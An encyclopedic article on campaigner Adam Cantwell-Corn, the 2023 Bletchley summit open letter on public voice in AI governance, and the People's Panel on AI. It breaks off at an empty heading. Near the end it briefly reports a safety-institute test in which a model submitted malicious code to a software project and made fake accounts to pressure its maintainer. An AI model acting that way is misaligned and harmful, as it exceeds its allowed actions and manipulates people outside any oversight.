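# Adam Cantwell-Corn on public participation and civil society voice at AI summits

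## Who Adam Cantwell-Corn is and why he wants the public to have a say over AI

Adam Cantwell-Corn is a British campaigner who argues that people affected by artificial intelligence (AI) should share in decisions about it. He is the policy lead on AI at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British trade unions. From January 2023 until 2026 he worked at Connected by Data, a campaign group that wants communities to have a powerful say over data and AI. There, he and his colleagues pursued that aim through an open letter about the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a panel of randomly chosen citizens who met alongside the summit, and campaigns on data protection law and AI at work.

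### From local news to AI policy

Cantwell-Corn's background is in human rights law, youth work and community organising, according to his staff profile at Connected by Data. He co-founded the Bristol Cable, a local magazine that its community owns outright. He and Alon Aviram ran a five-year investigation for the Cable that began with a tip-off in a kitchen where a co-founder was working as a porter. According to the Orwell Foundation, two men got out of slave-like conditions and a notorious Bristol employer had to answer for them. In 2019 the Cable won the local journalism prize at the British Journalism Awards, which Press Gazette (2019) organises. InPublishing lists Cantwell-Corn, Aviram, Matt Woodman and Will Franklin as joint winners.

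He then worked for a not-for-profit that advised public services on problems such as health inequality and public participation in city government. He joined Connected by Data in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time of the summit letter he was its Senior Campaigns and Policy Officer, and he later became Head of Campaigns and Policy. He worked largely with unions. In *Adam's leaving blog* (May 2026), he recalls working men's clubs at the Port Talbot steelworks and picket lines at Amazon's Coventry warehouse, and announces that he is moving full time to the TUC, where he had already been working part time. Early in 2026 the TUC's *Workers and Machines* newsletter reported that the government had picked him for a panel of outside experts on AI in the public sector.

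Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data in March 2022 to work on data governance, meaning decisions about who may collect data, what they may do with it and who else may have it. The pandemic had suddenly made sensitive data about health and travel useful to everyone, and in *Why we’re winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) writes that she wanted the people affected by such uses to have a joint say in them. In her founding statement, *Connected by data*, Tennison (2022) writes that campaigners had no story as attractive as "you own your data" and that organisations had few practical methods for deciding collectively. Organisations also faced no legal pressure, so a company could hold a citizens' jury, dislike the answer and carry on as before.

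She also set the group up to run for only three to five years, and it plans to close in 2027. Others would have to continue its work after that, so the group put effort into a network of civil society organisations (charities, rights groups, campaigns, trade unions and others outside government and business), which Cantwell-Corn helped to build.

### The argument for collective governance

In February 2023, three weeks into the job, Cantwell-Corn set out his case in *Weeknotes*, a diary the group's staff publish. He started from a line he credited to the philosopher Deleuze, that machines are social before they are technical. If so, the questions people once asked about mechanised looms also apply to algorithms: who owns the machine, what it is for, whom it affects, and whether those people have a say.

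Cantwell-Corn argues that organisations use data in aggregate and the impact falls on society, so the governance of data "must be collective too".

He doesn't defend the first premise, but Tennison had already defended it at length. A bank used to decide on a loan by looking at the applicant's own record. Now, Tennison (2022) explains in *We need a more collective approach to data governance*, it predicts from what similar people did. The second premise concerns effects that no one can see or consent to alone. A customer overcharged by an insurer sees only one price, and the pattern shows up only across a group. Other effects, such as those on elections or on the market power of large firms, have no single victim.

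These premises most directly imply that individual consent cannot adequately protect people. A person who refuses to share data gains little protection if the software is trained on data from people like them, and a person who agrees may expose others. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when a Facebook user took a quiz, the company gained access to data about that user's friends. Tennison compares the situation to food, where people can decide for themselves whether to eat raw cookie dough but rely on regulators to keep plastic out of vegetable balls.

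Cantwell-Corn adds that, in politics, how people frame a problem defines what they do about it. If they see the problem as individuals lacking control of their data, the obvious remedies are better consent forms or a right to sell the data. Neither remedy addresses what an organisation can do to a whole neighbourhood with pooled data. The claim about framing seems right, and it explains why a campaign group would spend money on storytelling. But companies can choose frames too, so the claim is no evidence that treating data as a collective problem is better.

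In a second *Weeknotes* entry from the same month, Cantwell-Corn draws a distinction that the rest of his work relies on. Data protection law gives rights to data subjects, the identifiable people whose personal data someone processes. He also wants attention given to "decision subjects", the people a decision affects, whether or not it used their data.

Suppose a logistics firm records how fast people pick items at its Leeds warehouse and uses those records to train software that sets hourly targets at a new site in Derby. The Leeds workers are data subjects. A woman who starts work in Derby gets a target of 120 items an hour, and none of her data was used to set it. If she asks the firm for everything it holds on her, she will receive her payroll details and perhaps the target, but not the Leeds records that explain why it is 120. With respect to the target, she is a decision subject, and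 data protection rights give her little help.

The idea came from others. Tennison (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*, written evidence to Parliament, traces the term to scholars such as Reuben Binns and credits Salomé Viljoen with the point that decisions about one person can rest largely on data about others. One of Tennison's examples is an electricity company that studies customers with smart devices and then changes the hours of cheap tariffs for everybody.

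The Derby case by itself shows only that the worker should have some right to an explanation and an appeal, which is an individual right. The argument for a collective right also depends on the fact that the target binds everyone on the site and no new starter can negotiate it alone.

### Objections and replies

Even if governance must be collective, the public may not need a new role in it, because Parliament is also a collective body. Himmelreich (2022) makes a similar argument in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, that wider participation in AI decisions overlaps with existing governance and is not required for legitimacy. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive side of government than bring more people into more decisions.

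Tennison grants that elected parliaments already make collective decisions about data, for instance when they require a census or let hospitals share records in an emergency, but she replies that they cannot make every decision. No MP will set the pick rate in Derby, for example. A labour inspectorate might, though, and Himmelreich could accept a stronger inspectorate. Her reply shows that someone below Parliament has to decide, but leaves open whether it should be a group of citizens.

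Cantwell-Corn gives a different answer, which is stronger at least for the workplace. In Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, he calls organised workers "an essential countervailing power" to technology companies, employers and the government. The government is on that list because it has its own interests as an employer, a buyer of software and a promoter of AI. In *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, a policy paper for the TUC, he puts public spending on private technology providers at £14 billion a year and objects that ministers have also signed memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere outside the normal procurement process. A general election gives voters only an imprecise check on such arrangements.

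The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, addresses a related worry, that democracies are slow, polarised and bad at listening to experts. Zimmermann concedes most of it but replies that control by corporate boards is worse. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, while allowing that democratisation may have real drawbacks. The comparison with corporate boards is a good answer to anyone who would leave AI to the companies, but it does little against Himmelreich, who would not. Supporters of participation also set limits on it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, worry, among other things, that participatory exercises might substitute for legitimate democratic government and regulation. The defensible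 claim is that participation should supplement elected government where that government is distant or is itself a party to the dispute.

Another objection is that the public lacks the competence to make decisions about AI, since most people cannot read a model evaluation. The usual reply is to divide the labour. *The urban right to AI* (2026) has residents decide the objectives, the constraints and which risks are acceptable, while experts work within those limits. Zimmermann agrees that the whole public need not become AI experts. Davies and Tennison (2025) add in *The Participatory Turn* that members of the public make informed and nuanced decisions about AI when invited to.

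Questions of values can't be cleanly separated from technical ones. How many false alarms to accept from a fraud detector is a question of values, but nobody can answer it sensibly without knowing the consequences of each setting, and that knowledge comes from experts. The public's answer therefore depends a good deal on who briefs them.

Cantwell-Corn's TUC paper describes another sort of competence. In 2016 the Legal Aid Agency automated the assessment of barristers' fee claims without consulting its case workers. The system got 19 per cent of claims wrong, against 3 per cent for the case workers, and a union representative was central to finding the fault. This is decent evidence that people who do a job know things its software designers miss. We can infer little from it about citizens drawn at random, who have no such knowledge.

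Participation also takes money and time, and Himmelreich argues that these demands create injustices of their own. Davies and Tennison, who were both colleagues of Cantwell-Corn, reply that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for fast, large-scale public input. *The urban right to AI* recommends that cities match the effort to the risk and count what a failed deployment would cost them. These replies address the total cost better than the question of who has to give up their time, and Tennison admits that many small organisations cannot afford citizens' juries.

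The hardest objection is probably about who speaks for "the affected". If everyone affected by a popular chatbot had to have an equal say, much of the world would get a vote on it. In practice some people represent the rest, and organised interests may capture that role. The powerful may also pick their own partners. Birhane and colleagues recall that British colonial administrators in 1920s Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate. They also cite the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's warning that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful say they listened while changing nothing.

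Cantwell-Corn has no general solution to this, and he is fairly candid about the difficulty. In *Weeknotes* in December 2023, he observed that the members of the civil society network did not all share the same analysis. In his leaving post, he explains that the network stayed a forum because a formal coalition would have excluded too many groups. A forum like that can coordinate its members but has no mandate from the public. The TUC has a stronger claim to speak for others because it represents 47 unions and more than 5 million workers. In July 2025, the pollster Survation asked 2,605 adults on the TUC's behalf about the direction of technology, and over half of voters wanted workers, unions and the public to help shape it. That is some evidence of demand, but it does not establish which workers or which members of the public should be involved.

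### Three routes to a say

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate the different things "a say" can mean. Cantwell-Corn and his colleagues have used at least three routes to getting one, and the Derby warehouse case shows how they differ.

Organised groups, such as a union and a few charities, can write to the firm or to a minister and demand that the targets change. They bring experience and can keep up the pressure for years. But they have less authority to speak for people who aren't their members, and the firm can ignore the letter.

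A deliberative panel is a small group of the public that hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. Organisers usually choose the members by sortition, a lottery adjusted so that the group resembles the population. Such a panel can claim to show what ordinary people would think about warehouse targets if they had time to look into them, but it may include nobody who has worked in a warehouse. It also normally disbands after reporting, which leaves no one to insist on its advice. Tennison had this weakness in mind in 2022 when she wrote that participative approaches "lack teeth".

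The remaining route is enforceable rights and collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates with the employer on behalf of the whole workforce. A legal right to an explanation would oblige the firm to say where the 120 came from. A recognised union could then refuse the figure and bargain for a lower one, or for a share of whatever the faster work earns. Cantwell-Corn's TUC paper calls bargaining a key means for workers to gain from AI, and this is the only one of the three routes in which the other side has to respond. But it depends on workers having both legal rights and a union, and the same paper acknowledges that some of the sectors most exposed to AI, from low-wage platform work to professional services, have very few union members.

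## The open letter on the Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) singled out two dangers: misuse, such as a criminal using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to the international bodies already dealing with them and to national policy.

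Officials limited the summit to around 100 participants because they wanted a small, focused discussion. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, also cited the small venue, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He said the only companies there would be those building the most powerful models, and that the aim was to scrutinise them.

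The guest list fits these reasons only loosely. The size of the venue explains why the list had to be short, but not who was on it. The government published the list on 31 October as *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It includes 27 governments, 7 multilateral bodies, 40 companies and 46 academic and civil society organisations, but no trade union. Palantir, Sony and Salesforce are on it, though none of them was building the most powerful models. About 150 people came to the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

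Universities and research institutes took many of the 46 places. The rest included groups that work on the harms of existing AI, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and groups focused on catastrophic risks from AI, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

### How the letter came about

In 2022 Tennison began bringing together civil society groups that were working on a government data bill. She had an unrestricted grant and recalls that she mainly wanted to stop the groups from duplicating each other's work. This grew into the Data and AI CSO Network (CSO stands for civil society organisation). Its members have submitted joint amendments to legislation, publicised each other's research and hosted events together. Cantwell-Corn counts the Bletchley letter among the network's most prominent interventions.

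Three organisations coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, the TUC and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. Cantwell-Corn was Connected by Data's media contact and published its press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. In *The UK AI Summit*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who signed after the launch, credits all three organisations with drafting the letter, so it is best treated as their joint work.

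More than 100 organisations and individuals signed the open letter. The organisations included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International and Mozilla, and unions such as Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists. The individuals included Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council. The press release correctly describes the signatories in one place as organisations, experts and campaigners, but in another as organisations alone.

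Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports that the International Trade Union Confederation, another signatory, has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories. The American federation AFL-CIO, with 12.5 million workers, also signed. These figures can't be added together, because the AFL-CIO and the TUC both belong to the international confederation. A federation's signature also reflects the views of its officers, which its members may not share.

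The signatories complained to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They said it focused on the remote "existential risks" of frontier systems, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, while people were already losing jobs and being denied loans because of algorithms. They also objected that the corporations that built those systems were seeking to shape the rules. The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work that followed.

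At the launch, Cantwell-Corn objected to the "unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests" and called the summit a failure to give different communities an equal seat. He wanted AI policymaking in general rethought to steer the technology in a democratic and socially useful direction. He didn't mention existential risk. Others spoke more harshly about the agenda. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group criticised its focus on "future, apocalyptic risks", and Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI's future shouldn't be left to "tech bros and politicians".

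### Were affected people marginalised?

The guest list included 40 companies but no body that represents employees. MPs as well as unions complained about who was left out. In the Commons on 9 November, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why the creative industries had been excluded, and two Scottish National Party MPs asked the same about the devolved governments. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, replied that the summit lasted only two days and not everybody could attend, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

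The government's better defence is that it consulted people beforehand. Officials and partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK ran or planned 24 events. In its summary of these events, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government recorded worries about jobs and bias, along with calls to hear the public's views. It says these views helped shape the summit's discussions. But none of the six partners it named was a union, and people who speak at a preparatory workshop have no say in what the summit agrees.

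The signatories accurately described the involvement of civil society as a whole as "selective and limited". Mozilla and the AI Now Institute both signed the letter and had places at the summit. Burke went further and said that the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices", which is true of only some such groups.

### Did the agenda neglect present harms?

The complaint about existential risk is only partly borne out, because at most a few of the roundtables on the first day were about that risk. The government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from that day, four of them about risks. One dealt with misuse, one with unexpected leaps in capability and one with loss of control. The fourth, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, covered effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality. Its participants concluded, much as Connected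 by Data argued, that governments should actively involve a wide cross-section of citizens in how AI is used.

The signatories would have had a stronger case if they had objected to the word "frontier". Most of their examples (dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions based on a postcode, predictive policing) involve fairly simple software, which fell largely outside the scope of a summit about the most capable general-purpose models, however much harm it did. The Institute for the Future of Work pointed out in *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) that work was not on the formal agenda. At the institute's conference that week, a representative of the Communication Workers Union described how AI was pushing postal workers to make more deliveries in each shift for no extra pay.

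The government had said that other processes were better suited to harms like these. That division of labour is reasonable if the other processes are working, but in Britain, at least, the process was not producing any law. In March 2023 ministers had published a white paper saying they expected to pass a law requiring regulators to take account of its AI principles. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science and technology committee, pointed out to Donelan that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, contained no such bill. She answered that ministers would have to legislate eventually but shouldn't rush.

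### Were the companies shaping the rules?

Companies had a large role in the summit. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published their safety policies just before it began. On the second day, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Sunak then closed the event by interviewing Elon Musk, who owned one of the invited companies.

The claim that the companies also set the agenda is an inference. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributes the shift towards catastrophic risk partly to the influence of American technology firms, but considers their involvement useful because rules are unlikely to work without their support. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* treats the term "frontier AI" as a hint of industry influence because it echoes the name of an industry body, the Frontier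 Model Forum. This is weak evidence, since the government said it had drawn on definitions from both companies and civil society.

The companies also disagreed among themselves. A company can resist regulation by playing down existential risk just as well as by talking it up. LBC's *Elon Musk says AI is 'one of the biggest threats to humanity'* reported that Nick Clegg of Meta called fears about the end of civilisation overblown and warned against heavy-handed regulation.

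A better complaint is that Bletchley produced no binding rules and left companies to write their own policies. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked Donelan what would happen if a company decided to stop cooperating. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reports that a review by 15 academics found leading companies' policies fell short of the government's best practices. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*.

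### The statement from inside the summit

Some civil society guests published their own statement after the countries present signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint text on AI's risks and opportunities. The AI Now Institute's *Civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation to address well established harms* lists 12 names, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Schaake.

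These guests agreed with the open letter on the main points, which is useful evidence because they had attended the summit. They wrote that the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society, and that as "a limited few" they could not speak for the communities affected. They also warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the leading experts would concentrate its power.

The two documents differ mainly in what they ask for. The letter's signatories wanted a place in the discussion and did not name any law. The guests wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, settle who is liable when things go wrong, and give regulators power to impose sanctions. They also insisted that companies must not assess themselves. One of the 12 guests was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank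 that works on extreme risks, so people worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination could evidently sign the same demands.

### The case for a narrow summit

Many AI researchers considered frontier risks urgent well before Bletchley. Earlier in 2023, signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak was milder, saying that people needn't lose sleep over it yet but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it happened. A sound reason for giving such a risk its own meeting is that nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, whereas a lender can withdraw a biased loan system and compensate the people it turned down.

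A narrow agenda may also have made agreement easier. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union took part in the declaration or signed it, and the UK set up a permanent AI Safety Institute to test new models. Gill writes in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that this package would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin of Oxford's Blavatnik School accepted that concerns about the dominance of very rich companies were legitimate, but thought the summit was a very good idea and well executed.

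Those most worried about frontier AI were less satisfied. Six months later, 25 leading AI scientists warned that progress since Bletchley had been insufficient (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, 2024).

These arguments support the summit's focus on frontier AI much better than they support its guest list. A union could have attended a meeting on that subject, and its members would have had as much at stake as anyone. But campaigners can't assume that a more representative summit would have chosen a different subject. In a nine-country poll for a UK government body, most people in each country shared experts' concerns about controlling future AI and about its misuse for cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*.

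In reply to the charge that they were ignoring the future, the signatories wrote that tackling today's harms successfully would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Mary Towers of the TUC made much the same point to Sky News, whose report Newsio's *Elon Musk and ChatGPT boss jet in for UK’s AI summit* (2023) reproduces. She said the government should address future harms, but not at the expense of tackling existing ones. The argument is convincing about institutions, because a regulator that can demand an independent test of a hiring tool has some of the powers and staff it would need to demand one of a frontier model. It is much less convincing about the technical problem, because fixing a biased hiring tool teaches engineers little about keeping control of a system that can plan and deceive.

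The word "remote" is less accurate now than it was in November 2023, when the roundtable on loss of control described current systems as relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. None of those limits applies in the same way to the agents of late 2026. In October 2026 the institute founded at Bletchley, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported on one of its own tests in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. An Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and it says no harm resulted. A month later Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover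 within three years, according to Forbes Australia.

Neither the test nor the warning shows that a catastrophe is coming, and researchers still disagree about how likely one is. But calling the risk "remote" suggested that governments could safely leave it until later, and that no longer looks right. Concern has also spread far beyond the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and Steve Bannon were among the signatories of a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks. They wanted the ban to stay until there was strong public support for lifting it, so they were demanding a public say over the risk that the Bletchley signatories had played down.

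Even so, the present harms are real, and the two causes may compete less than both sides assumed in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, speakers called existential risk science fiction from the opening address onwards. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussion of current harms as "notably muted" as well.

### What the letter achieved

The letter received wide press coverage. The organisers' own list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 items from eight days, beginning with an exclusive in the Financial Times and including the BBC's evening television news. The number is somewhat inflated because ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and a trade magazine ran the same story under the same headline, and each appears as a separate item. The letter's website had about 4,600 visitors.

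An effect on the government is harder to find. When Donelan reported to the Commons a week after the summit, neither she nor the MPs who questioned her mentioned the letter, though several MPs raised the same complaints. In the official summary of the summit, participants asked for current harms to be tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. That was close to what the signatories wanted, but the participants had their own reasons for asking. Sunak did talk about work in his closing remarks. The Institute for the Future of Work offered three possible explanations for this, none of which was the letter: American influence, the civil society guests and the week's fringe events.

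Looking back in May 2026, Cantwell-Corn made a moderate claim for the letter, writing that it "helped to pull AI's societal harms into the frame". The coverage supports this as far as the media are concerned. He thought the network had done more good, though less visibly, by building the relationships that any effective movement needs. He helped to build the network, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and relationships are difficult to measure. Still, Tennison was moving towards a similar view by the end of 2023, when she wrote that she had started to see joint action like the letter as another form of the powerful voice her group advocated.

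She also saw that the network might have more influence if all its members pushed for the same few changes, but that some would then have to drop the causes they existed to promote. The letter largely avoided this problem because its more than 100 signatories could support a request to be included in the discussions without agreeing on what they would say.

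## The People's Panel on AI and public voice at later summits

The Bletchley letter called for affected people to have a say. In the same week, Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public, the People's Panel on AI, to London to follow the summit from outside and give their views on it. Connected by Data has since tried to get public deliberation added to later summits.

The panel seems to have been mainly the work of Cantwell-Corn's colleagues. Tim Davies, Connected by Data's Research and Practice Director, wrote its main bulletins. The firm Hopkins Van Mil facilitated the discussions, as it announced in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023). Davies does not mention Cantwell-Corn in the bulletin introducing the panel or the one setting out its recommendations. The "Adam" he thanks in the second is Adam Poole, a panel member. The panel was unrelated to Greater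 Manchester's People's Panel for AI, which grew out of a project that Manchester Metropolitan University began in 2022.

### Eleven people and a week of events

The panel's main subject was the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London and around the UK from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Its organisers wanted to widen the discussion beyond the safety of frontier AI. The consultancy Milltown Partners ran it with organisations including Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google DeepMind and Barclays.

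To find members, the Sortition Foundation wrote to people who had voluntarily joined a list, and more than 490 expressed interest. The foundation then chose 12 of them by a lottery adjusted for traits such as gender, ethnicity and past experience of AI. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that the members were aged 22 to 70, with equal numbers of men and women, and that some were completely new to AI. They came from across England, but none came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Twelve people joined the first call and 11 finished.

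A lottery like this corrects only for the traits it takes into account. People who sign up to a list of potential panellists, and then offer to spend a week on AI, are probably more interested in public affairs than their neighbours are. The group also had only 11 members. If one person in ten holds a certain view, there is about a 31 per cent chance that nobody in a random group of that size will hold it.

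The members met for two hours on Zoom on 25 October and spent four days in London the following week, about 30 hours in total at seven hours a day. They attended Fringe sessions at the British Library, tried out generative AI tools and discussed their hopes and fears with researchers. On the Thursday they watched recordings of the summit's first-day closing session, in which working groups reported their conclusions. They then questioned four experts about who should do what in governing AI. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) lists them as a government official, a philanthropist, an academic and a researcher from the Institute for the Future of Work. None of the four worked for an AI company, although the members heard industry speakers at the Fringe.

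They spent Friday morning drafting recommendations and presented them that afternoon to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla and techUK.

### What the panel recommended

The members made seven recommendations, which Davies gives in full in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. Three of them are about who takes part in decisions. The panel wanted a global governing body for AI in which citizens would sit with governments and impartial experts. It wanted a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions, with evidence from roundtables of specialists. It also wanted a continuing national conversation, including a future for the panel itself. Its members pointed out that the state already trusts citizens to make serious decisions as jurors.

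The remaining four are about what those decisions should achieve. The panel asked for more public education about AI, from the classroom to the workplace, and for training to help people into work alongside AI, perhaps paid for by a fund that employers would contribute to. It also asked for a shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs, and for transparency from everyone involved.

Some of these recommendations would be much more useful to a minister than others. Recommending a vision of AI serving human needs settles very little, because almost nobody would object to it. The training fund recommendation is more useful because it specifies who should pay.

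The members had firmer views on regulation than their recommendations show. In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report the AI Fringe published in early 2024, one member asks how anybody can regulate without repercussions. Connected by Data, which edited the panel's chapter, writes that members wanted binding law with consequences for breaking it. But the members did not call for penalties in any of their seven recommendations, perhaps because they had only one morning to draft them.

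The panel also reviewed the summit and the Fringe. Its members wanted more about climate change, the power of technologists and the harms of social media, as the letter's signatories might have hoped. But they also wanted practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Unlike some of the letter's backers, they evidently didn't treat catastrophic risk as a distraction from present harms.

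### The flight recorder

The panel's most concrete idea was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which it gave as an example of transparency. Investigators recover the data from an airliner's recorder after an accident. The panel wanted something similar for AI that would protect a company's intellectual property but that people could share openly when things went wrong.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which chest scans a radiologist reads first, and a patient with a tumour waits seven weeks because the scan was near the bottom of the queue. A recorder would have stored the scan, the model version, the priority it gave and any change staff made, in a form nobody could alter. An investigator could then find out whether the model had ranked the scan wrongly or staff had overridden a correct ranking. Without the record, the hospital and the supplier could go on blaming each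 other.

The panel left such details open, including the important one of who could see the record. It recommended open sharing after a failure. In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, Connected by Data describes an audit trail available to investigators and inquiries when that is in the public interest. That right is narrower, since the patient's family might never see the record, but it is easier to defend because the record would contain medical data and perhaps trade secrets.

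The comparison with aircraft is weaker in two other ways. A plane crash is hard to miss, but people harmed by an AI system may never find out, so somebody would need the power to examine the recorder before anyone complained. And a log of what a model did won't necessarily show why. To find out why the scan was ranked so low, engineers might have to examine the model itself, which intellectual property protection would tend to prevent. Companies would also need a legal duty to fit the recorder, so the idea depends on the binding regulation that the panel left out of its list.

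### How well the panel worked

An independent evaluator, funded by the Ada Lovelace Institute, followed the project. The institute also supported the panel and had a seat on its advisory group, so it was not a disinterested funder. On the Thursday, the evaluator described the project as highly ambitious and praised the flexibility of the team and the members. The panel had not yet written its recommendations, so these comments only reflect how the week was going.

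Janet Wiegold, a panel member, told a later discussion that the week was exhausting and that members woke at three in the morning to write down questions. She also said several of them called it life-changing. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that a project put together in six weeks would not do deliberation justice. She came to think the speed had helped, and Connected by Data reports that she was trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other work. Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive of techUK, said the panel's presentation was the most important AI event of the week for him to attend, but noted that some of its points were already part of the debate.

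These reactions come from people who gave up a week for the project, helped to run it or chose to come and listen. They are good evidence that the members took the task seriously, but weaker evidence that their advice was better than what the government could already get.

Tennison and Davies write in *Let's give people power over AI* that the members' feelings about AI also changed. Fear was the predominant emotion at the start, they write, and people grew more hopeful as they learned the limits of current systems. The starting point may have been more mixed, because when the organisers asked for one-word feelings on the first call, the answers included "curious", "potential" and "intrigued" as well as "frightened" and "nervous".

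One of the limits that reassured people was that ChatGPT could not answer questions about that day's weather, because its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Chatbots can now look up the weather. A panel that met today would see much more capable systems and might feel less hopeful. The result is some evidence of how learning about AI affects people, but we can't treat the hopefulness of November 2023 as the settled view of an informed public.

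In its chapter of *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, Connected by Data accepts that no single group can speak for the whole public and that the panel's members disagreed on some points. It argues that people who knew little about AI on the Monday could, by the Friday, contribute points that the debate would otherwise have lacked. In response to doubts about cost, it says that such a panel takes only a small share of a large event's budget.

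A harder problem is that Connected by Data, which exists to argue for public participation, asked the panel, among other tasks, to envision how people might take part in future decisions about AI. A group that spends a week on that question will probably recommend more participation. Outside firms chose the members and ran the discussions, which helped guard against a stacked panel, but the organisers still chose the question. The training fund and the flight recorder are more informative because the organisers had less of a stake in them.

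Nobody at Bletchley had to respond to the panel, either. Connected by Data concedes that such a review may give the public influence over policymakers without making them decision-makers, and evidence of even that influence is hard to find. In March 2024 Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a conference that she knew of no consultation process that would meaningfully engage citizens on science and technology. Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reports that Margaret Colling, a panel member, spoke at the same conference. McLean may have been thinking only of permanent official channels, but she was one of the people more likely to know if the panel had much influence in Whitehall.

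The panel lasted longer than most. Its members kept meeting monthly on Zoom and spoke at a techUK summit and a schools conference. Connected by Data had not planned for this and promised support only until the end of March 2024, while it looked for sponsors.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Early in 2024 the group used Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7* to ask the organisers of future summits to run a similar review alongside each one, funded by the event's sponsors. The next hosts were South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026.

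The summits' subject matter broadened. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes Seoul as focused on security and innovation, Paris on AI's effects on the economy and society, and New Delhi on inclusion and development. But a summit can discuss society without including the public, and at Paris even discussion of current harms was muted.

Connected by Data's documented activity around these summits was mostly peripheral. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* lists a Computer Weekly review of the Seoul summit among the articles that cited the group. Davies and others worked on options for a global citizens' assembly on AI and on PAIRS, a symposium for people who research and practise participation. PAIRS first met in 2025, and its 2026 meeting took place alongside the New Delhi summit.

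Members of the public were heard inside the venue at New Delhi. On 20 February 2026, the University of Sheffield held a panel at the British Pavilion that included a few minutes of recordings of students from a school in Luton. The students talked about how generative AI affects their education and how they want it governed. Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* calls this exceptional. It may well have been, but delegates could not question a recording, and the students had no way of knowing whether anyone with power was listening. Members of the People's Panel had met a government official face to face, although the panel never got inside Bletchley.

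### The Citizens' Track

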